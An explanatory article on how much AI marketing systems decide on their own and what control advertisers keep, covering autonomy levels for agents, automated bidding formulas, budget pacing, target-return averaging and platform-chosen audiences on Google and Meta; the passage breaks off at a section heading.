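# How much AI marketing systems do on their own, and what control people keep over them

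## The decisions in a marketing campaign, and how older tools divided them

In AI marketing, software built on a statistical model makes some of a campaign's choices, such as what to pay for an advertisement, who sees it, what it says, and how to answer a customer who writes back. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as delegation, in which a marketer supplies an objective, a budget and some constraints, and software works out the specifics within them.

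AI marketing systems differ in their autonomy, which is how far they choose and carry out actions without a person directing or approving each one. They also differ in how much control people keep, which is the power to set limits beforehand, to approve or refuse an action, and to see, stop or reverse it afterwards. More autonomy does not always mean less control. For example, bidding software may set thousands of prices a minute with nobody watching, but within a price limit that a person set the week before. Examining a campaign one decision at a time helps show what a business has handed over.

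### The eight decisions

| Decision | What it settles | The older way of making it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The result the campaign is for, such as sales or enquiries | A manager chooses it |
| Budget | How much to spend, and how to split it between campaigns | A person sets a daily amount |
| Audience | Which people should see the ad | A person picks places, ages, interests or a customer list |
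| Placement | The site, app or page position where the ad appears | A person selects sites or networks |
| Bid | The price to offer for a click or a showing | A person types a maximum price |
| Creative | The text, images, sound and video | A copywriter and a designer make them |
| Reply | What to tell a potential customer who responds | Staff answer, or a fixed message goes out |
| Measurement | Which customer actions count as success | A person defines them |

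Google's *Review your account history* describes a change log with similar headings, including budget, bidding, audience, ad and conversions. Measurement comes last in the table, but it affects many of the decisions above it, because whoever chooses the number that software optimizes for is in effect instructing the software.

That number is usually a count of conversions or their total value. A conversion is a customer action that the advertiser has defined as valuable, and Google's *Conversion action* gives an online purchase and a phone call as examples. An advertiser can define several, such as counting newsletter sign-ups separately from enquiry forms. Google's reports also include "modelled" conversions, which are its estimates of actions it could not see directly. So the figure that an automated system is meant to increase depends partly on what the business chose to count and partly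 on the platform's estimates.

The bid enters an auction whose outcome the advertiser does not control. Google holds an auction every time someone searches or visits a site that shows ads. In an example from Google's *The ad auction*, someone searches for "pizza delivery". The system first finds ads whose keywords, the search terms that advertisers have chosen, match the phrase closely enough. It discards ineligible ads, such as those aimed at another country. It then gives each remaining ad a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the context of the search and other factors. Ads below a minimum score do not appear, and the rest appear in order of score.

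A better ad can therefore beat a higher bid at a lower price. The bid is a maximum, and Google notes that the advertiser often pays less. When the next person searches for pizza, a new auction runs and may end differently. Raising a bid by 15% therefore improves the ad's chances in each auction without guaranteeing a particular result.

### What the older tools did

Scheduled email is the simplest of the older tools. A person writes the message, chooses the recipients and sets the time, and the software sends it. Hand-picked audiences work in much the same way. The advertiser specifies the towns, age range or customer list, and the platform shows the ad to people who match.

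Manual bidding gives a person the same direct control over price. Google's *Manual CPC bidding* describes how an advertiser sets a maximum cost per click for a whole ad group (a set of ads that share keywords) and can then set different maximums for single keywords or placements. Google warns that certain optional features can raise the actual bid above the maximum.

If-then rules were a step closer to automation. The advertiser sets a condition, an action and a schedule, and the software changes the account whenever the condition holds. The standard example in Google's *Set up automated rules* is a rule that raises a keyword's bid whenever the ad drops off the first page of search results. In January 2012, Google raised the limit from 10 rules to 100 and added a way to undo a rule's effects, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Now With 100 Automated Rules & Undo Option*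 (2012).

With all of these tools, a person could work out each action in advance. Anyone with the rule and the day's figures could tell what the rule would do, and Google offers a preview that shows it. The consequences were harder to foresee. Google's *Tips for using automated rules* describes a rule that lowers the bid when few people click. The lower bid moves the ad down the page, where still fewer people click, so the rule lowers the bid again. Rules also have no order of priority, so two rules that act on the same keywords at the same time will both run. A rule set to start at 9 a.m. may run at any point up to 11. Google advises setting minimum and maximum bids and running a new rule once before letting it repeat.

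### Prediction, generation and agents

Three later kinds of system weakened even the first sort of predictability, in different ways. Rijo describes them as layers that arrived about a decade apart and now run side by side.

Prediction systems estimate how likely an outcome is and act on the estimate. The main example in advertising is automated bidding. Google's version, Smart Bidding, sets a bid for each auction using signals such as device, location, hour, browser and the exact words of the search. Google's *About Smart Bidding* says the system weighs more factors than a person or team could compute. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it also implies that no advertiser could check a single bid by recalculating it. The same class of model now scores sales leads and chooses when to send emails, so some businesses no longer send scheduled emails at a fixed time.

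Generative systems produce the ad itself. A person can know that the software will write a headline without knowing what it will say. Agents, the newest kind of system, are built on a language model that plans several steps and uses tools to carry them out. A person may give an agent a goal and learn only later which steps it took.

The dates of these tools overlap more than the idea of layers suggests. Advertisers were setting search bids by hand in the early 2000s. According to Rijo, Adgorithms, a company founded in 2010, was already selling its product Albert as the first fully autonomous AI marketing platform. The word "autonomous" in a brochure is therefore weak evidence of when a system was built or how it was designed. Salesforce announced Einstein, a set of AI features for its sales and marketing software, in September 2016. Google finished introducing generated ad text for English-language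 advertisers in the United States and Britain in February 2024.

Soon afterward, in October 2025, a group of advertising technology companies launched a protocol for media-buying agents. A month later Google announced the general release of Ads Advisor, an assistant that can answer questions about an account and make changes to it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolling Out Ads Advisor & Analytics Advisor* (2025). Meanwhile, some manual options are disappearing. Rijo reports that Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the date to retire the maximum-price field in new campaigns that use automated strategies.

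### Five levels of autonomy

The word "automated" is too coarse to describe these arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and divides it into five levels according to the role left for the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these levels, traces the idea to a much older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

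At level 1 the user is an operator. In a marketing campaign, the person would plan and run everything, and the agent would help on request, perhaps by drafting headlines. If the agent makes suggestions unasked, it acts on them only after the person agrees. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The person and the agent both plan and do some of the work, and the person can edit the agent's plan or take over a task halfway through. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the person for preferences and expert knowledge. The person can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly.

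A level 4 agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

The five names describe the person's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out another scale in which "consultant" is the AI's role, at a level where the AI acts only when a human calls on it. A supplier that advertises a "consultant" agent could be using either scale.

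Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, would behave at each of the five levels. A developer can make a strong model ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act at all. An agent that has only a calculator and runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. For an advertiser, what the agent can change and whether it asks first are therefore separate settings.

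The distinction between levels 4 and 5 is the weakest part of the scale. Feng and colleagues point out that the two levels carry similar risks if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result. They leave open how to keep approval from turning into "meaningless rubber stamping". For example, a manager who accepts forty bid changes with one click is nominally a level 4 approver but is close to being a level 5 observer.

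The proposed test for assigning a level has another problem. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent succeeds often enough. A poor agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and receive a lower level than its design warrants, so the result again depends partly on capability. For a marketing product, it is safer to check the settings to see what the person can do.

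### Control before, during and after

The levels mostly describe what happens while an agent works. They give less detail about the limits a person set earlier, which can differ a great deal between two systems at the same level. Sorting human control by when it operates is therefore useful.

People set limits, such as a maximum bid, a budget or a list of permitted operations, before the agent acts. Limits are the only kind of control that can keep up with an auction, because they need nobody's attention while it runs. However, they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, and they hold only if software outside the agent enforces them, since the agent may not follow a written instruction to spend carefully.

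Approval lets a person review an action before the system takes it. Google wrote in April 2026 that Ads Advisor will "ask for approval before taking action in your account". The reviewer can consider facts that no rule anticipated. But approval takes time, and its value depends on how carefully the person reviews the action.

Afterwards a person can read the log, stop the system or reverse what it did. Google's *About change history* describes a record that goes back two years and shows who changed what, with some gaps. A change made through Google's programming interface may appear under "Google Ads API" or the name of a tool instead of the name of the person behind it. Most changes from the last 30 days have an undo button.

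Google lets advertisers undo the changes made by automated rules, but only in reverse order, starting with the latest run. If a rule raised ten bids by £1 and someone later adjusted one by hand, the undo restores only the other nine. It also does not refund the clicks that the advertiser bought in the meantime.

### One bid, raised by 15% in four ways

Suppose a shoe shop bids at most £2.00 a click on the keyword "leather boots", and the bid should rise by 15%, to £2.30.

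| Method | Who decides | Who can foresee it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | The person at the keyboard | That person, exactly | That person, at any time |
| By a rule | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance | Anyone with the rule and the data | Whoever can pause the rule; a bid cap also stops it |
| By automated bidding | The system, in each auction, towards a target that a person set | Nobody for a single bid; the advertiser roughly, for the average | Nobody for a single bid; the advertiser can move the target or pause the campaign |
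| By an agent | The person or the agent, depending on the instruction | The person, if the agent shows its plan first | An approver, if the set-up has one; otherwise whoever can withdraw access |

The manual case needs little comment. The person looks at the sales, types 2.30 and knows why.

In the second case, the shop has a daily rule that raises the bid by 15% if the ad is off the first page. The first run raises the bid to £2.30 and the second to about £2.65. With a cap of £3.00, the increases end at the third run, which would otherwise reach £3.04. Without a cap, five runs in a row double the bid to just over £4, which may surprise the person who wrote the rule, even though each step follows from it.

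Automated bidding has no fixed keyword bids, so a shop that would once have raised a bid by 15% instead changes its target, say from an average of £20 per conversion to £23. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* says the system reacts immediately to such a change. Tal Akabas, a Google product manager, has explained that it can scale bids in proportion to the new target, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Target Changes Don’t Reset Learning*. Bids should then rise by about 15% on average if nothing else changes, though any one bid may rise by far more, or fall, depending on who is searching and when. People can't approve each bid when the system, as Google describes it, can set millions every second across campaigns, so they instead control the target, the budget and whether to pause the campaign.

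The agent is the hardest case to classify. TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?*, by the head of marketing at an advertising network, gives the example of an advertiser who tells an agent to raise bids by 15% on the top three performers. The advertiser has set the percentage, but unless the instruction also specifies whether to rank by clicks, sales or profit, the agent has to choose. That choice determines which campaigns get more money. If the advertiser had asked only for more boot sales this week, the agent might have decided on the 15% increase itself, or written a new headline instead.

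The same article warns that an agent working from last night's data will miss a competitor's announcement this morning. It gives no figures for this risk, and its author works for a company that sells advertising, but the argument doesn't depend on figures or on the author's neutrality. A rule would miss the announcement too, but whoever writes a rule can list in advance everything it might do, which is usually impossible for someone who gives an agent an open-ended goal.

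These methods can also be layered. In an account with automated bidding, an agent would change the target, and the bidding system would then set the bids. A person who approves the agent's change would be approving the new target without seeing any of the bids.

### Why one product can sit at several levels

A level therefore applies to a decision, and a product that makes several decisions can have several levels. Even a single feature can have more than one. In automated bidding, the advertiser alone decides the target, and the system follows it in setting each bid, which the advertiser can at most observe. Calling the whole feature "level 5" would miss the advertiser's control over the target, and calling it "level 1" would miss nearly everything the system does.

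Google's AI Max, for example, bundles several automated features for search campaigns. One matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, another rewrites ad text, and a third chooses which page of the website the ad leads to. Advertisers can turn them on separately, and Google's automatic upgrades turn on different features depending on what a campaign used before. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You* advises checking each campaign, because two that both show AI Max as enabled may be automated to very different degrees.

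Permissions divide a product in the same way. Google publishes a connector, an interface through which an outside agent can reach an ad account. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*, reports that the version of 2 November 2026 lets agents write ad assets and labels by default. An agent using it could add an asset without anyone's approval, if its owner had set it up that way, but could not change the budget.

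## Automated bidding and budget control

No person approves individual bids in automated bidding, so the advertiser's control depends on how the budget and the target shape those bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on this question. All 26 authors list Google as their employer, but the survey covers published theory and does not include the formula used in Google's own product.

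### One auction, step by step

Suppose a shop sets a target return on ad spend of 4, meaning $4 of sales for each $1 of advertising (Google writes this as 400%). Someone then searches for "leather boots".

The system first predicts what a click from this person would be worth. If it estimates a 2% chance of an order and an average order of $200, the predicted value is $4. It then multiplies that value by a number based on how the campaign is doing against its budget and target. If the multiplier is one half, the system bids $2. In a simple second-price auction, the winner pays the highest competing bid, so if that bid was $1.30 and the person clicks, the shop pays $1.30.

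The system records that cost at once, but 98 out of 100 such clicks bring no order, and the other two may take days to bring one. As results arrive, the system adjusts its multiplier for later auctions and, more slowly, its predictions.

The expected return on this click is $4 divided by $1.30, or about 3.1, which is below the shop's target. The system still did what the shop asked.

### Where the bid comes from

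A campaign may face thousands of auctions a day, and the system has to choose which ones to win. Let v be the predicted value of an ad showing and p its price. Let x be 1 if the system buys the showing and 0 if it does not. B is the budget, τ (tau) is the target return, and Σ means the sum over all the auctions. The system's problem is then:

maximise Σ vx

subject to Σ px ≤ B (total spend stays within the budget)

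and Σ vx ≥ τ Σ px (total value is at least τ times total spend)

The quantity to maximise is total value. Profit does not appear, and cost matters only through the two constraints.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to assign each constraint a multiplier. The budget's multiplier, λ (lambda), is the extra value the campaign would gain from one more dollar to spend. The target's multiplier, μ (mu), is the extra value it would gain if total value could fall one dollar short of the required amount. A constraint that isn't limiting the campaign has a multiplier of zero.

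Each purchase adds v to the total, uses p of the budget, and moves the campaign v − τp towards its target, or away from it if that number is negative. Its net worth to the campaign is therefore:

v − λp + μ(v − τp) = (1 + μ)v − (λ + μτ)p

The system should buy whenever this is above zero, which means whenever:

p < v(1 + μ)/(λ + μτ)

In a second-price auction, p is the highest competing bid. A system that bids exactly the amount on the right therefore wins every showing that is cheap enough and loses the rest, without knowing any price beforehand. This gives the formula:

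bid = v(1 + μ)/(λ + μτ)

Aggarwal and colleagues derive the same formula in different notation. They prove that an advertiser who bids with it, using the right λ and μ, buys the same showings as a planner who knew every price in advance.

If only the budget binds, μ is zero and the bid is v/λ. When λ is 5, another dollar of budget would bring $5 of sales, so the system pays at most $1 for each $5 of predicted value. If only the target binds, λ is zero and the bid is (v/τ)(1 + 1/μ), which is always more than v/τ. In the boot example, the system bid $2 for a click worth $4, which is what the formula gives when τ is 4 and μ is 1. A person who sets a target of 4 might expect it to pay at most $1 for that click.

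The derivation depends on the second-price rule. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid is a more complicated function of value. Google's ad exchange, which sells space on other companies' sites, has used first-price auctions since 2019. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about auctions in which a bidder buys several units and pays its bid for each one. Search auctions with several ad positions also differ from the simple model. The formula therefore shows how a budget and a target work together, but an advertiser could not use it to recalculate a Google bid.

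### How pacing keeps spending to a plan

The system has to estimate λ and μ, because it can't see the day's later auctions. For the budget, a simple method is to start from a spending plan and correct λ whenever spending departs from it:

new λ = old λ + η × (actual spend − planned spend)

Here η (eta) sets the size of each correction, and λ never goes below zero. Suppose the plan is to spend $10 an hour, λ is 2 and η is 0.05. If the budget is the only limit in effect, the system bids $2 for a click worth $4. If it spends $14 in an hour, λ rises to 2.2 and the bid for the same click falls to about $1.82. If it spends $8 in the next hour, λ falls to 2.1 and the bid rises to about $1.90.

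Aggarwal and colleagues describe a version that makes this correction after every auction. (Their printed equation swaps the two spending terms, which would raise bids after overspending and contradict their description.) They report that the value lost compared with perfect foresight grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so a hundred times as many auctions bring about ten times the loss. The proof assumes that values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, which would not hold if, for example, a rival held a clearance sale.

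The method also has practical weaknesses. In simulations, *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) compared its own method with a correction rule of this type and with a PID controller, a common engineering tool for correcting errors. Both older methods tended to use up the budget before the day ended. This comparison deserves some caution because the paper was promoting its own alternative.

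Automated bidding systems usually combine pacing with a hard spending limit. In *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025), the spending plan is a soft target that changes over time, while a separate check on the remaining budget prevents overspending, even if a poor forecast makes the morning's bids too high.

A campaign with both a budget and a target needs two corrections, and Aggarwal and colleagues cite work showing that running them one after the other without coordination can perform badly and break the constraints. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) gives a simple rule for campaigns with both a budget and a cap on the average cost per customer action. The system calculates one multiplier that would spend the remaining budget exactly and another that would meet the cost cap exactly, and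 uses the smaller. The paper proves that this is the best single multiplier, provided that higher bids always cost more and never bring less value. Under this rule, raising the budget of a campaign held back by its cost cap should change nothing.

Some swings in spending come from the interaction between competing bidding systems rather than from the advertiser's settings. Most competitors may be using similar software, and each system reacts to prices that the others help to set. The survey describes a case in which three bidders with simple algorithms can cycle through bids forever, even though a stable set of bids exists.

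Meta lets advertisers on Facebook and Instagram turn off pacing. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* explains that pacing, the standard setting, adjusts the bid through the day to spread out the spending. "Accelerated delivery" instead enters every eligible auction at the full maximum bid, which suits a flash sale but may use up the budget early.

### How an average of 4 can include purchases that return 2

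According to Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, a target return applies to all conversions together. Some may return more than the target and some less, and the system tries to make the overall return match it. Suppose the shop's target is 4 and the system can buy three blocks of impressions (showings of the ad) at $100 each. The shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods (a 40% gross margin).

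| Block | Cost | Sales | Return on this block | Average so far | Gross profit less ad cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $800 | 8 | 8 | $220 |
| Second | $100 | $400 | 4 | 6 | $60 |
| Third | $100 | $200 | 2 | 4.67 | −$20 |

If the budget allows, the system buys all three blocks. Together they bring in $1,400 of sales for $300 of advertising, an average of $4.67 per advertising dollar, which is comfortably above the target. But the third block brings in only $80 of gross profit for its $100 of advertising, so the shop makes $260 from all three blocks when it would have made $280 from the first two.

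It would buy a fourth block like the third, because that would bring the average to exactly 4. Even though its report would show the campaign on target, the shop would lose another $20.

This happens even though the shop's target return of 4 is well above the 2.5 it needs to break even at a 40% margin. The break-even figure applies to each purchase, but the target applies to the average, so the first block earns enough to offset a good deal of poor spending later. Setting an average lets the shop control the overall return on its advertising, but it doesn't stop the system from buying ads that return less than break-even.

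A target of 6 would have stopped the system after the second block, but the shop can find that number only if it knows the return on each block, and the number changes with the market. If the first block had brought in $1,200 instead of $800, the average for all three would be 6 and the system would buy the third block again. Reporting gross profit as the conversion value does not solve the problem either. The equivalent target would be 1.6, and the three blocks would still meet that target with an average of 1.87.

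A different objective would solve this problem. The survey describes systems that maximise value minus payments, the usual assumption in economics. If the value is gross profit, such a system would bid up to $80 for the third block, so it would not buy it at $100. Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers then have to express value in money, which many find hard. For example, a business that wants enquiries may not know how much an enquiry is worth.

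With an ordinary target, an advertiser can check the return on the last dollars spent by comparing two settings. If a higher target cuts spending by $100 and sales by $200, the last $100 returned $2 in sales per dollar, whatever the average was. Small changes in sales are hard to distinguish from chance, so the test needs time and a fairly large campaign. The $20 loss assumes that the customer never buys again. A shop whose new customers usually come back might reasonably accept that loss and buy the third block.

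Meta's cost cap works on the same principle, since Meta describes it as a limit on the average cost per result. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) goes further by assuming that advertisers judge only cumulative results, never single auctions. This is probably true of many advertisers, which means few of them would notice the third block.

### When the budget runs out first

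A tight budget can hide the problem. Under the theory, if the shop had only $200 to spend, λ would rise, bids would fall, and the system would buy only the two best blocks. The campaign would return 6, above its target of 4.

Google's statements in 2026 leave some doubt about whether its systems still lower bids when a campaign's budget is short. In a June post for developers, Google (2026) wrote that budget-limited campaigns with a target would aim for that target instead of lowering their bids. The same post said the update changed labels but not bidding behaviour. However, Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* refers to "new bidding behavior" on several campaign types. It asks advertisers to review budget-limited campaigns by 17 August 2026, especially those doing better than their targets, and says Google will not adjust targets or budgets for them.

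If the behaviour has changed, advertisers can no longer rely on a small budget to keep returns high. The shop's $200 would bring in $1,200 of sales at a return of 6 but $800 at a return of 4. The shop would have to raise its target to get back to a return of 6.

### What the advertiser still sets

| Setting | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Total spending over a week, a month or a campaign | The exact amount on a given day |
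| Target | Average return, or average cost per conversion | The return on any one purchase |
| Conversion actions and values | What counts as success, and how much | Anything the business does not record |
| Exclusions | Traffic the campaign never buys, such as one type of device | The price of everything else |
| Bid limits | The highest price per click, where the platform offers a limit | Whether a click below the limit is worth buying |

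No person approves the predicted value, the multiplier or the bid. When an advertiser sets a target return, Google also ignores their existing manual bid adjustments, such as paying 20% more in the evening. The one exception is a −100% device adjustment, which excludes that device.

Bid limits are the closest remaining equivalent to the old maximum price per click. Google offers them only in portfolio strategies, where several campaigns share one target, and only for search and shopping campaigns. Google advises against using them because a limit may stop the system from reaching the target, but a limit may also be the only setting that prevents an unusually expensive click.

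Optional features can change the target itself. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, lowering a target generally raises bids uniformly across all searches a campaign matches. The exploration feature instead raises bids on particular kinds of search that were previously out of reach, and the advertiser accepts a lower average return in exchange. In Google's example, a 200% target with a 10% tolerance becomes an effective target of 180%.

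### Daily overspending

A daily budget is an average on both platforms. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can spend up to twice their daily budget on any day and up to 30.4 times their daily budget in a month. With a daily budget of $10, the limits are $20 a day and $304 a month. If ads run past a limit, Google covers the difference, so a day with $23 of clicks costs the advertiser $20. Campaigns that pay only for conversions have a monthly limit but no daily one.

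The monthly figure became more important on 1 June 2026, when Google changed how it paces campaigns that run only on certain days of the week. If a campaign had a $100 daily budget and ran on 20 days of the month, Google used to aim for $2,000 in spending. It now aims for $3,040, 52% more, unless the advertiser lowers the budget. A campaign with the same budget that runs on ten days can spend $2,000, twice as much as before. The spending limits did not change, and Google told advertisers they needed to act only if the change affected their spending goals. An advertiser who had used the schedule to hold down the monthly bill could therefore see it rise without changing any setting.

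Meta's documents give different limits on how far a day's spending can exceed the daily budget. *Budgets*, updated in November 2025, gives 25%, so an advertiser with a $10 budget could spend $12.50 in a day. *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, updated a month earlier, gives 75%, as does a notice to advertisers quoted in Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility*. The notice also gives a weekly maximum of seven times the daily budget. Loomer describes the higher figure as a change that Meta was rolling out, so the 25% page may be out of date, and 75% is the safer figure to plan for.

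Budget sharing raises the maximum further by letting Meta move up to 20% of one ad set's daily budget to another (an ad set is a group of ads with its own budget and audience). An ad set with a $10 daily budget can receive $2 from other ad sets and then spend 75% more than the combined $12, or $21 in a day. Its weekly maximum rises from $70 to $84.

Advertisers who need a firm total can set one. Meta will not charge more than an ad set's lifetime budget unless the advertiser changes the delivery settings. *Campaign total budgets are now available* (Braverman, 2026) announced a similar option for Google's search, shopping and Performance Max campaigns, in which the advertiser sets one amount for a period of days or weeks. The platform still decides how much to spend each day.

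### Learning periods

After a campaign starts or changes significantly, the system needs results before its bids settle. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* says this can take up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. A conversion cycle is the time from a click to the conversion, plus any reporting delay if the business imports its conversions from another system. If customers take two months to convert after a click, three cycles last about six months.

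Google's advice on what restarts the learning phase is inconsistent. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026) reproduces help text that Google added in July 2026. In it, Google gives a standard learning phase of 7 to 14 days and warns that frequent changes to budgets, targets or conversion goals will reset it. But Search Engine Journal has reported that Google said changes of target do not reset learning. The two statements are partly compatible, because bids react to a new target immediately, but Google advises allowing one or two conversion cycles for the campaign to reach it.

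Meta's *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info* lists three statuses for an ad set: still learning, finished successfully, or failing because it produces too few results. A significant edit returns the ad set to the learning phase. Jon Loomer (2025) says these edits include new ads, changed ads, new targeting and large budget increases, though what counts as significant is vague and has changed over the years. He also thinks advertisers worry too much about the status, because an ad set that never leaves the learning phase can still be useful.

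A person can stop a campaign at any moment, but adjusting it well takes patience because the system goes through a learning period after a change. A manager who corrects the target every two days may never see the effect of any one correction. Meta advises changing a bid or budget no more than two or three times a day, and only early in the day, because the system has to find a new best bid each time.

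### Wrong values, late conversions and too little data

The system bids in proportion to the predicted value, so an error in that value causes a proportional error in the bid. Suppose a fault on the shop's website records every order twice. The system then counts $4 of sales for every $2 that customers spend. If its target is $4 of sales per advertising dollar, it will appear to meet the target when the shop is really getting $2. At a 40% margin, the shop loses 20 cents on every advertising dollar. The budget limits the total loss but doesn't help the shop detect the error.

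An error that affects every order equally is easy to correct. If it doubles the recorded value of every order, for example, doubling the target restores the old bids. Changing the target can't fix an error that affects only some actions. If the shop counts each newsletter sign-up as worth $50 when the true figure is $5, the system shifts ad spending from reaching people who buy boots to reaching people who like newsletters. The shop has to correct the value or mark sign-ups as a "secondary" action, which Google records but does not use for bidding.

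Delayed sales can also make a profitable campaign look like it is failing. Suppose the shop spends $100 a day and eventually earns $500 from it, but half of the sales arrive more than a week after the click. A manager who looks at the past week will see a return of at most 2.5. If the manager concludes that the campaign is failing and raises the target, the system will cut back on profitable advertising. Google therefore advises managers to leave out the most recent days when judging results, excluding as many days as conversions normally take.

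The system faces the same delay. It can measure its spending within moments and correct λ quickly, but until the sales come in, it has to estimate the return largely from predictions. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies bidding when the system has only an estimate of each value. If the estimates are too high, a campaign's predicted return can meet the target while its actual return falls short, and the shortfall is discovered only after the money has been spent.

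Small campaigns have too few results to learn from. In late 2024, Google required at least 15 conversions in 30 days for most campaigns with a target return, and about 300 for campaigns that promote apps. If conversions occur independently, a campaign that averages 15 a month will often get 11 or 19 by chance, about a quarter below or above its average. At 300 a month, the typical swing is about 6%. Order values also vary, which makes the return noisier. With only 15 orders, it is hard for the system or the manager to tell whether a poor month is due to chance or a badly set target.

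Google recommends fewer, larger campaigns and suggests that one target shared across a portfolio of campaigns may work better than separate targets. This gives the system more data, but it also averages results over a broader range of ads. Strong results from a boots campaign can then offset weak results from a sandals campaign.

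## Campaigns in which the platform chooses the audience and placement

An advertiser who uses automated bidding in an ordinary search campaign still picks the keywords, and so knows roughly who the ad is for. Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ take over that choice as well. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some assets (pictures, video and text). The system then decides who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*).

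Rijo attributes the growth of Advantage+ to a privacy feature Apple introduced in April 2021, which removed most of the identifiers Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Meta now has to estimate many of the links between ads and purchases, which takes more data than any single advertiser has.

### From a budget to an ad on a screen

Suppose the shoe shop runs an Advantage+ campaign for boots, and someone opens Instagram, where there is room for one ad. Meta has very little time to choose from tens of millions of ads. The first step, retrieval, cuts these to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Andromeda, a system that Meta introduced in December 2024, handles retrieval. It keeps ads in a layered index, so it can skip whole branches without scoring every ad in them.

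Larger models then rank the remaining ads by predicting what the person would do on seeing each one. Ads discarded during retrieval are not ranked, however high their bids. Meta (2024) explains that its older models relied on thousands of signals designed by engineers, and that it has rebuilt them to learn from the sequence of a person's past actions.

An auction decides which ad each person sees. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's list of the factors that count: the bid, the estimated chance that people will act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance. A simplified version leaves out quality and relevance and multiplies the bid by the chance. If the shop bids $40 for a purchase and this person has a 0.5% chance of buying boots, showing the ad is worth 20 cents. If a furniture company bids $60 for a purchase and the chance is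 0.2%, showing its ad is worth 12 cents, so the boots ad wins. The furniture ad may win for the next person. The boots campaign's audience is everyone for whom its ad won, and the system doesn't need a description of the shop's customers to find them.

Placement works similarly, because each position has its own price and predicted results. Suppose 1,000 showings in the Facebook feed cost $10 and bring one sale, while 4,000 showings in an outside app cost $8 and also bring one sale. A system that minimises the cost per sale will buy space in the app, even if the shop would rather not appear there.

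Performance Max applies the same principle across Google Search, YouTube, Maps, Gmail, the Discover feed and the outside sites in Google's Display Network.

The predictions depend on what the ad shows, so advertisers' choice of pictures has partly replaced their choice of audience. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Andromeda* quotes Meta's advice of April 2025 that "creative diversification" now matters more than niche targeting. Producing varied ads can take a lot of work. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*, the agency founder Aaron Edwards describes a client's request for 300 assets that grew to 1,000 after his team planned for four types of customer. He thinks a few distinct concepts work better than many small variations.

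### Suggestions and binding limits

An advertiser can still describe an audience in Advantage+, but according to Rijo, only location and minimum age are firm limits in practice, and Meta treats the other entries as suggestions. Suppose the shop asks for women aged 25 to 40 in Ohio who like hiking. If the system predicts that a 60-year-old man in Ohio who never hikes will buy, it could show him the ad, but it could not show it to a 24-year-old or to anyone in Texas.

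| What the advertiser enters | Effect under Advantage+ audience |
|---|---|
| Location and minimum age | Binding |
| Gender, maximum age and interests | Suggestion |
| A list of people to reach | Suggestion, unless the advertiser makes it binding |
| A list of people to exclude | Binding, according to a marketing agency |

Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* says developers can make a customer list binding by setting a "relaxation" field to zero. The agency in the last row, MV3 Marketing, gives existing customers and recent purchasers in its glossary as examples of exclusions that Meta honours. A glossary is weak evidence for a setting this important, so an advertiser who depends on an exclusion should test it.

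Strict settings can also make a campaign lose its Advantage+ status. Rijo reports that a campaign counts as Advantage+ only if its budget is set at campaign level, its audience setting is open enough, and it restricts no placements. Excluding one placement from the campaign is enough to lose the status, but excluding it for the entire ad account is not. Meta's spokesperson Alisha Swinteck told Marketing Brew that the delivery system does not penalise advertisers for opting out. She also said that a campaign with too many manual controls may switch to "Advantage+ off", and that Meta may then prompt the advertiser to turn automation back on.

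Performance Max also treats some audience settings as hints and others as restrictions. An advertiser can supply an "audience signal", such as a list of past buyers, as a hint, but the system can show ads well beyond that audience. Exclusions do restrict who sees the ads, but only as well as the advertiser's data allow. If half of the shop's customers are missing from its list, a campaign that excludes existing customers can still advertise to that half.

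### Controls that disappeared and controls that came back

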